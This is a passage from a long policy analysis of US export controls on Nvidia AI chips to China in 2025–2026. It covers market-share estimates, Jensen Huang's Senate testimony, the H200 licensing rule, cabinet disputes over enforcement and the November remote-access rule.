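Lutnick made that less likely by announcing the plan on television. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found his remarks "insulting" and that Beijing told technology companies to halt H20 orders. In China, talk of foreigners selling an addictive product recalls the nineteenth-century opium trade. Beijing had already been trying for years to reduce its use of foreign chips, but Lutnick gave supporters of that policy a strong argument. Other governments could also hear his remarks. The administration was asking them to build on American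 technology so that they would not depend on China, while its commerce secretary was describing dependence on America as something the US could exploit.

### Nvidia's shrinking share

The available estimates of the Chinese AI chip market do not measure quite the same thing:

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95% | None given | Huang |
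| 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | Bernstein, an investment research firm |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC |
| All of 2026 | About 8% | About 50% | Bernstein's forecast |

IDC's count and Bernstein's forecast can hardly both be right if they cover the same chips. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34 percent of a market of about two million. Even if Nvidia sold none in the rest of the year, its share for 2026 could fall to 8 percent only if the market's second-half sales were more than triple those of the first half. The two firms may count different products, or Bernstein may measure value rather than units. IDC does not say whether its figure includes the B200 and B300, which US rules barred from sale to China. If it does, part of Nvidia's remaining share consists of chips that Washington was trying to keep out of the country.

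All the estimates put Nvidia's share far below where it started. Huang has often complained that the export controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. The timing partly supports him. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips for two decades, but Chinese companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia before the controls, and the bans then gave Huawei customers it had not been able to win.

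But Nvidia did not recover in China when Washington allowed the H20 to return. Two months later, in September 2025, Beijing told China's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, Axios reported at the time. By October 2026, Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to import even the chips that US rules allowed, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency". By some measures, Huawei's newest Ascend 950 chips are roughly comparable to the H200.

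Bans seem to have sped up the replacement of American chips, as defenders of sales argued, though the critics also seem right that sales could no longer stop it. If the US had consistently allowed sales of good chips to China from 2022, most Chinese developers might have stayed on Nvidia. Beijing might still have closed the market, but it had less reason to do so when there was little domestic supply to protect. By July 2025, Chinese chipmakers had products and customers, and their government had seen what a cutoff could do.

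The 15 percent charge also worked against the doctrine. Krishnan argued that revenue lets a chipmaker advance faster. As Axios pointed out, the same must be true of American companies, and the government was taking some of their revenue. The charge would come to $1.2 billion on the $8 billion of H20s that Nvidia had hoped to sell in one quarter.

### Huang's case before the Senate

Huang was still making the argument when he met with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2025.

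In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) set out three principles. He argued that the US is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and get more of them than any other country, and that open models, which anyone can download, are important to American innovation. The second principle is a concession to people who want the US to have a lead, since it accepts that other countries should wait. It sets no minimum wait, so a delay of a few months would satisfy it.

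Under questioning, Huang argued that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government allowed it. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, called that "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, had opened the hearing by saying that the race was "not simply about market share". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accusing Huang of having spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

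Nvidia has an obvious interest in the outcome. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it matters for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how attached Chinese developers are to CUDA or what Nvidia's market share was before the controls. Huang also told the senators that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. That admission damages his case, which rests on predicting how the Chinese government will behave. He knows a great deal about why developers choose a platform, but the weak steps in the argument are mostly about what governments will do.

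His difficulty in tracing chips is another problem for the doctrine. He told Senator Andy Kim that Nvidia struggles to identify the end users of its chips because companies that rent out computing power stand in between. Without knowing who uses American chips, a government can't reliably measure their market share or supply them to some customers while withholding them from others.

### Chips, models or applications?

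Huang spoke of infrastructure, the layer Nvidia sells. Krishnan wanted American companies to lead in models and applications as well, and suggested measuring this by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. He admitted that China's tokens would be hard to count. People can also download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines, where no one records the tokens.

American companies can lead in chips while trailing in models. Suppose that of every 100 tokens the world uses, American models on American chips produce 40, Chinese models on American chips produce 40, and Chinese models on Chinese chips produce 20. American chipmakers then have the 80 percent share that Sacks called winning, but American model developers have 40 percent. If Washington had refused to sell chips for Chinese models, some of the 40 tokens those models produce on American chips might have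 moved to American models and some to Huawei's chips. The sales policy depends on a guess about how many would go each way.

Dario Amodei raised this objection on the same day and at the same event as Krishnan's remarks. Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells models, argued that exporting chips to China defeats the purpose of winning the stack, because even older chips help Chinese developers improve the models that compete with American ones. Krishnan answered by pointing to Huawei's lost revenue. Both could be right, because Krishnan was defending the chip layer of the stack and Amodei the model layer.

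Sacks was also worried about Chinese success in AI models. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of coding ability in July 2026, he called this "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He used it to argue for lighter regulation of American AI. But if a Chinese model's success is concerning whatever chips it runs on, then chip sales that help train such models have a downside that the chip figures don't measure.

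Which layer matters most depends on what the US wants from its market share. If it wants income to fund the next generation of chips, hardware sales are enough. If it wants influence over what AI systems tell their users, or over whose safeguards they carry, it needs people to use its models. The power to cut a country off comes mainly from chips and cloud services, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the American debate for focusing too narrowly on semiconductors, leading models and the cloud, and starts from a wider definition of the stack. A year after the H20 decision, Lutnick still did not say which part of the stack had to succeed. Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026) quotes him at a G20 event in September 2026 calling the stack's success around the world "an incredibly important part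 of my portfolio".

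## December 2025 and January 2026: selling China chips a step behind the best

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, in return for a 25 percent payment that the government would collect as the chips passed through the United States. He excluded the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, and the Rubin generation due to follow them. BIS turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later.

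Trump said in his post that the sales would support American jobs and taxpayers without harming national security. He complained that Biden had made American companies spend billions on weakened chips that nobody wanted. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the decision came after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Trade diplomacy may therefore have mattered as much as any theory about AI. Trump did not say how far ahead the United States should stay, so the best evidence on that is the rule.

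### The January rule as a statement of aim

The rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. For buyers in China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved these chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the seller meets several conditions:

- **American buyers come first.** Exports must not delay any American order for the seller's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
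- **China gets at most half as much.** Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received.
- **No military users.** The seller must confirm that no military or blacklisted organization will use the chips, either directly or over a network.
- **An American laboratory tests the chips.** It checks a sample from each batch to confirm that they are no more powerful than the license allows.

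In the preamble, BIS cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". A few paragraphs later it set a much lower standard, writing that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

A country with 95 percent of America's computing power would meet that second standard. Sullivan had wanted the ratio between the best American chip and the best one China may buy to be as high as possible, and he never said when officials could stop tightening the controls. The older sliding scale kept the ratio roughly steady. The January wording only requires that it not fall below 1, so BIS gave no point short of parity at which officials should stop loosening the controls.

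This may be a little unfair to BIS, since the phrase describes the purpose of the conditions, and the performance limit itself keeps China well short of parity. But BIS did not name a larger margin in the rule. Its mention of "supply capacity" is useful because the term covers the number of chips as well as their quality.

Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, but it can get case-by-case review for one in China. This is odd, because American officials would probably find the data center in Malaysia easier to inspect. The difference makes more sense as part of a deal in which every chip had to travel from the United States to China than as a way of managing military risk.

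### How far behind is a step?

The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Against the new limit, the ratio is 36,000 / 21,000, or about 1.7. Against the H200 itself, at about 15,800, it is 2.3. If the best chips double in performance every 1.43 years, these ratios can be turned into time:

lag in years = 1.43 × log<sub>2</sub>(ratio)

That puts a chip at the limit about 13 months behind the B200, and the H200 about 20 months behind. The gap looks larger against the newest chip on sale when the rule came out. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated their figure of 3.54 by comparing the H200 with the B300, whose score depends on very low-precision arithmetic.

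They also compared processing performance per dollar. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much as the H20, the most powerful Nvidia chip that China could import before the change, and 2.57 times as much as the H200. With the H200, a Chinese company could therefore buy about twice as much processing performance as before on the same budget.

The cap on quantity depends on how many chips American customers buy. If they buy one million H200s, China may buy up to 500,000, which have a combined TPP of 7.9 billion (500,000 × 15,800). That is as much processing power as about 220,000 B200s. At their theoretical peak, the H200s could complete 38 simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each in 90 days.

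The cap applies to each product separately and doesn't count Huawei's chips, so it does not guarantee the United States twice as much computing power as China. If American customers also bought a million B200s, they would have 51.8 billion TPP in all, 6.6 times as much as China would have from its 500,000 H200s. If China also had a million Huawei 910Cs, at about 12,000 TPP each, the American advantage would shrink to 2.6 times.

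In the binding text, BIS bases China's cap on everything American customers have received since the product first went on sale, so sales from before the rule raise the cap. The cap no longer grows once Americans stop buying the H200 and move to newer chips.

### A sliding scale that doesn't slide

In January 2026, the policy looked much like the relative lead of the years before 2022, because China could buy a good chip from the previous generation while American companies bought the current one. The limit of 4,800 set in October 2022 had also looked like a relative lead until better chips came out.

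The limit of 21,000 is also fixed. BIS set no schedule for raising it and no date for reviewing it. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chip two years newer than the B200 would have a TPP of about 95,000, or 4.5 times the limit. The rule's summary (Federal Register, 2026) also confines the policy to chips already on sale in the United States on the day of publication, but the amendments to the regulations don't repeat this condition. If officials apply it, Nvidia can't design a new chip for China just below the limit, as it did under earlier limits with the A800 and the H20.

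So the rule raised the limit on chips sold to China once, without restoring the relative lead. Only later decisions can show whether officials meant to keep raising it, and which aim they had. Under the old sliding scale, the limit should rise when Nvidia brings out better chips, whereas under Howard Lutnick's idea of selling China something slightly better than it can make, it should rise when Huawei does. Huawei's Ascend 950 already rivals the H200 by some measures, so Lutnick's approach would soon require a higher limit.

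### The argument over China's compute

Supporters still mainly argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The January rule let supporters also argue that the United States could sell to China without losing anything. If American buyers really do come first, a sale to China adds to Nvidia's income and takes no chips from American AI companies.

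Read literally, that condition would block most sales during a shortage. Many of TSMC's customers want more chips, and the capacity it uses to make H200s for China could often make something for an American buyer instead. In practice, the seller certifies that it has met the condition, and BIS has to judge that claim even though the seller knows much more about the factory schedules.

Opponents of the sales argued that a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing on January 14 that because AI improves other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that he also said China would probably overtake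 the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. The witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they warned that more American chips could greatly help its AI companies and military.

Because China's own supply of AI chips is small compared with Nvidia's, even a modest share of Nvidia's output would add a lot to China's computing power. If all 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 were as powerful as the 910C, their combined TPP was about 6.9 billion. The 500,000 H200s in the example above would therefore provide more computing power than Huawei supplied in those six months. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027.

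The effect on the American lead is harder to estimate. If sales doubled China's compute and left America's unchanged, the tenfold advantage that Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated would fall to fivefold. If China's supply did not grow in any other way, the lead in time would shrink from about 20 months to about 14, again assuming that training costs fall fourfold a year. Someone who wants as large a lead as possible would consider six months a very large loss, but the sales would still meet the "do not exceed" standard.

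The loss would be smaller than this if some licensed H200s replaced chips that Chinese companies were already renting abroad or buying from smugglers. But chips in a company's own data center are more useful than rented ones that Washington can cut off, and smuggled servers cost far more. I would therefore be surprised if this substitution erased most of China's gain.

 

The safeguards against military use are sensible, but most of the information they rely on comes from the Chinese buyer. A seller has to give BIS a list of the companies that will use the chips over a network and a description of how the buyer screens its customers. A buyer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's permission to give undisclosed users models trained on the chips. The American laboratory tests only what the chips can do.

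Many Republicans in Congress sided with the opponents. On January 21, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for his AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and would ban Blackwell sales to China for two years (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). David Sacks opposed the bill and, according to ArcaMax, endorsed a post saying it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA". Trump was already withholding Blackwell chips, so the disagreement over those chips was mainly about who should decide. In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that export controls had strengthened the American advantage and called for an end to China's access to US technology (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech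 Competition with China* (2026)).

### What Washington licensed

BIS normally keeps its licensing figures secret, but Mast's committee published some of them in November 2026. The agency had approved 879,868 chips for China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

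BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what companies asked for. That is far from maximum denial, but it is a cautious way to pursue market share. The proportion doesn't reliably measure strictness, because companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. Officials don't seem to have been reluctant to approve the exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

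All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The licenses did not necessarily break the January rule, which bars sales to "military end users", a separate legal category. But the Commerce Department still approved large sales to companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's armed forces.

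### What Beijing let in

Few of these chips had reached China by the summer. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

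By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which had introduced its own case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside mainland China. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November.

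The table shows these figures as processing power, counting every chip as an H200. This overstates the totals for requests and approvals if some of those chips were weaker.

| | Chips | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 54 billion |
| BIS approved in the same period | 879,868 | 13.9 billion |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | 9.5 billion |
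| Most that Beijing might admit, as reported in July 2026 | Under 200,000 | Under 3.2 billion |
| Reached each of several large Chinese companies | About 10,000 | 0.16 billion |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company said it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. Kessler testified in July that only a very small quantity had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Either most of the 600,000 arrived later and Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales, or Reuters's two sources were wrong.

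Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even though demand for it was high. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could import limited numbers for training models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. This let Beijing use American chips where its own were weakest and save the rest of the market for domestic suppliers, which is nearly the opposite of what Lutnick had hoped for.

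On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports. Chinese companies were still buying other Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

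## November 2026: a divided administration, and what has lasted since Biden

In November 2026 two members of President Trump's cabinet disagreed in public over the chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted tighter limits to protect the American lead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes and enforces the controls, favored sales and feared a trade war. Trump said there were "two different views" and declined to call either wrong, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

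### Bessent against Lutnick

The dispute became public because of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents Chinese customers computing power from Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting restricted chips to China, which the company denies.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Trump had "made it very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". That appears to conflict with Trump's decision to sell China the H200. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, since the two chips have the same TPP and differ mainly in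 memory. A week later he described the H200 as the best chip China could buy and credited Trump with a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Lutnick's reasons are harder to establish because most accounts of them come from other people. In July 2025 he argued for selling China enough chips to keep its developers on American technology, and Newsroom America reported that he still held this view in November 2026. According to Waldvogel and colleagues, Trump had earlier told him to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips, but Lutnick resisted, arguing that they would start a trade war. Unnamed sources told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts against Megaspeed for the same reason. They also said that Bessent confronted him about Megaspeed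 in the White House Situation Room on November 5. The Commerce Department says the conversation never happened.

Commerce has given its own account of the Megaspeed case. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), it said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later.

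The two arguments attributed to Lutnick lead to different policies. If sales keep China dependent, tighter limits are always a mistake, but if the worry is a trade war, they may be a good idea once relations are more secure.

He and Bessent disagreed less about direct sales to China than their quarrel suggested. On November 20 Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had published Commerce's approval of almost 880,000 such chips for Chinese companies. Bessent wanted enforcement, above all against Chinese companies using better chips abroad. He argued that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, was for American AI companies to stay ahead. This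 is close to the aim of AI leadership from Biden's last fifteen months. But Bessent accepted sales that would shrink the American lead, so he was not asking for the largest lead possible.

In 2021 the Treasury argued for keeping China dependent, and the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) argued against it. By November 2026 Commerce was arguing for dependence, and the Treasury was working with the NSC on tighter rules. A department's position therefore seems to reflect who runs it more than its duties.

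Personal explanations are also possible. Bessent and Lutnick had both wanted the Treasury job in 2024. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm Lutnick ran before handing it to his sons, had worked with Southeast Asian data center companies that serve Chinese clients. Neither fact shows why Bessent or Lutnick took his position.

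### The remote-access rule as a statement of aim

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of saying that the rule it filed on November 16 was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Washington Post that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". The rule is therefore better evidence of what Bessent and the NSC wanted than of Lutnick's aims.

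Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy a B200 could often rent thousands of them in a country like Malaysia. Now a seller needs a license if it knows that controlled AI chips are going to a data center that gives companies based in China more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. In chips, the threshold is:

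12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

At their theoretical peak, 760 H200s would need more than four years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and could complete about 6 percent of it in 90 days. The threshold therefore hinders training a leading model but still allows plenty of fine-tuning, research and ordinary business use.

Most of the military work known from Chinese purchase records also falls below the rule's threshold. The 58 restricted chips that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought or rented add up to about 4 percent of it. Other rules restrict sales to military users in any quantity, but this one clearly has a different aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber espionage and disinformation among the dangers, but it describes the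 immediate purpose as making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI models on American chips. Like the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, it is concerned with who has the best models.

BIS counts chips per data center, treating data centers that are linked to share work as one. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s in each of ten unlinked data centers that have no other Chinese customers, for a total of 7,000 chips, without any of the data centers passing the threshold. It could hardly train one large model on them, because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and linking the sites would make them count together. But it could use them to run a finished model, since each user's question can go to a different site. The rule is therefore much better at limiting training than use, although BIS wants to limit both.

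The agency exempted "commercial recommender systems", which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Officials would have had no reason to do this if they wanted to hold back China's whole economy, so the exemption is evidence against calling the rule containment. It will also be hard to police, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

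BIS chose case-by-case review for these licenses. Its press release said the rule would bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments, but as written the rule is more lenient. The US does not let Nvidia sell B200s to China, but a data center in Malaysia can apply to rent them to a Chinese company and have its application judged on its merits. How strictly the rule is applied will depend largely on Lutnick's department, which leads the licensing.

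The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. This makes sense for security, since American companies are easier to supervise. It also suits the administration's aim, stated in the same press release, of promoting "the global adoption of American technology". But the license requirement gives the Malaysian competitor a reason to consider Huawei's chips. The administration had used this argument, among others, for dropping the Diffusion Rule.

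BIS's plans for dealing with other governments show a similar tension. In the November rule, BIS formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which it had criticized for downgrading dozens of countries, but also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or "downgrading" of their own status in the US export control system. Biden's officials ranked every country in advance, while Trump's mostly threaten to punish conduct, though that difference may matter little to the five named countries.

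### Good relations with Beijing as a third aim

Hours after the White House ordered the crackdown, Trump spoke as though the matter were still open. He told reporters that he would make a decision, and that if the US acted, "you could have a blow-up with China". He described one view as "you don't want to insult China" and the other as "do what you have to do".

The aim of good relations with China differs from both Bessent's and Lutnick's. An official who wants to protect the US lead considers what a chip would let China do, and one who wants market share considers whose chips the customer would otherwise buy. An official who wants good relations considers how Beijing will react, which may have little to do with the chip.

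A control that leads China to cut off minerals again could cost American industry more than it costs China's. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, and the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The two countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

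The aim seems to have shaped policy well before Trump described it. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. BIS had added 140 at once in December 2024. Neither of the other aims explains the lack of new listings well. Supporters of a larger lead wanted more listings, and someone concerned with market share has no reason to spare Chinese companies that compete with American ones. Curi and Caputo report that national security officials were frustrated by decisions to avoid antagonizing China.

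The weakness of the aim is that it gives Beijing influence over American security policy. If the prospect of Chinese anger can delay a control, the Chinese government has good reason to respond angrily to every control the US proposes.

Events in November suggest that Lutnick overestimated the immediate risk of a trade war. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. But when Trump landed in Shenzhen two days after BIS filed the rule, Xi Jinping met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Kyle Chan of Brookings had doubted that Beijing would react strongly, because he thought its more influential officials wanted to wean China off Nvidia's chips anyway.

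Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, was less reassuring. She said Chinese officials believed the new limits resulted from the administration's divisions, which made Trump "Xi's best option" for preventing more. The officials, she said, would have to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of his team before the next summit. If she is right, the warm welcome was an attempt to prevent further controls and is little evidence of how Beijing would respond if that failed.

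### What changed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on November 19, the day the remote-access rule took effect, but neither government announced any change to the chip controls. The meeting lasted about an hour and was their third of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

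The main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It followed a September agreement to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The US can keep such agreements while restricting chips because they concern how armed forces use AI. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the new agreement. The Chinese government's account also mentions more cooperation on AI and a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

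On his return, Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick and said everyone in the administration was following Trump's instructions. He also said the US did not want to decouple from China: "We just need to de-risk." Jake Sullivan had said almost the same thing in April 2023.

The leaders left the trade truce and a set of tariff cuts for their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The chip rule also leaves time for bargaining. Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Officials will know by then whether the truce has survived and could grant licenses generously or sparingly in response, though none has said they will.

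### Biden and Trump compared

| | Biden, October 2022 to January 2025 | Trump, January 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | "As large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, then leadership in AI | "Dominance" in AI and worldwide use of American technology, along with good relations with China |
| Best chip China may buy | H800 until October 2023, then the H20 | H20, with a ban from April to July 2025, then the H200 |
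| Equipment controls | Introduced in 2022 and widened in 2023 and 2024 | Kept, with a 2025 plan to add components |
| Third countries | Licenses for dozens of countries from 2023; a worldwide system announced in 2025 | Worldwide system dropped; the earlier requirements restored, with five more countries |
| Remote access | Mostly open; limits planned in the Diffusion Rule | Mostly open until November 2026, then licenses above 12,000,000 TPP |
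| Allies | Bargaining with Japan and the Netherlands over matching controls | Offers of AI export packages; threats against countries that tolerate evasion |
| Measure of victory | Size of the lead | Market share for some officials, size of the lead for others |

Practice stayed most consistent in the rules for third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also restored the earlier license requirements for three large groups of countries. The result is close to Biden's system of October 2023, with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil added. The firm adds that, for advanced chips, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, the legal basis for controlling chips made in Taiwan.

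The Trump administration also dropped the Diffusion Rule's limits on renting compute abroad, then returned to remote access eighteen months later with a rule that covers fewer countries and sets no national quotas. In the meantime, Chinese companies could keep renting.

Both administrations also tried to limit China's own chipmaking. Trump's officials kept the equipment controls, even though Lutnick argued that China could build its own chips anyway. The November rule gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer in certain countries is not a controlled data-center chip. BIS wants to stop those countries' companies from getting advanced chips made elsewhere, which was also the aim of Biden's officials when they introduced these checks in January 2025.

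The administration changed its practice on chip sales to China while describing its aims in much the same language as Biden officials. In January 2026 BIS still cited America's "technological superiority", and in November Bessent still spoke of keeping the lead and reducing risk. By then the performance limit for licensed sales had risen from 4,800 to 21,000, and BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips that it would previously have been expected to refuse. The administration changed its use of the Entity List about as much, without announcing it. China's chip supply changed less than the American rules did, but only because Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

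Trump's policy in November 2026 was clearly looser than what Biden's administration was planning in January 2025, which was to set limits for nearly the whole world. But it was stricter in most respects than Biden's policy in the first year of the controls. Until October 2023, China could buy the H800, which matched the processing performance of the best American chip of the time. In November 2026, the best chip China could buy had less than half the performance of a B200, Chinese companies faced limits on renting chips abroad, and the US restricted far more chipmaking equipment.

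### Congress tries to write the limits into law

Many members of Congress did not want to leave these choices to the administration. In July 2026 three measures on exports to China were moving into the annual defense bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Measures in the defense bill have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century.

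- **The AI Overwatch Act** would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China. After the House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed one version in January, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got his own into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).
- **The Chip Security Act** would have Commerce track AI chips to make sure that nobody diverts them.
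- **The MATCH Act** would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

These bills serve different aims. The MATCH Act makes most sense if the aim is the largest possible lead, and it would replace Biden-era bargaining with compulsion. Tracking chips is useful under almost any aim, because even supporters of sales to China need to know where the chips go in order to measure market share or keep them from China's army.

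A fourth bill, from Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, has passed the House and would extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not cover it. BIS worked around this gap in November by controlling the chips that go into a data center. It also requires a license when a data center that already has its chips starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". A law like Lawler's would give the remote-access rule a stronger legal basis.

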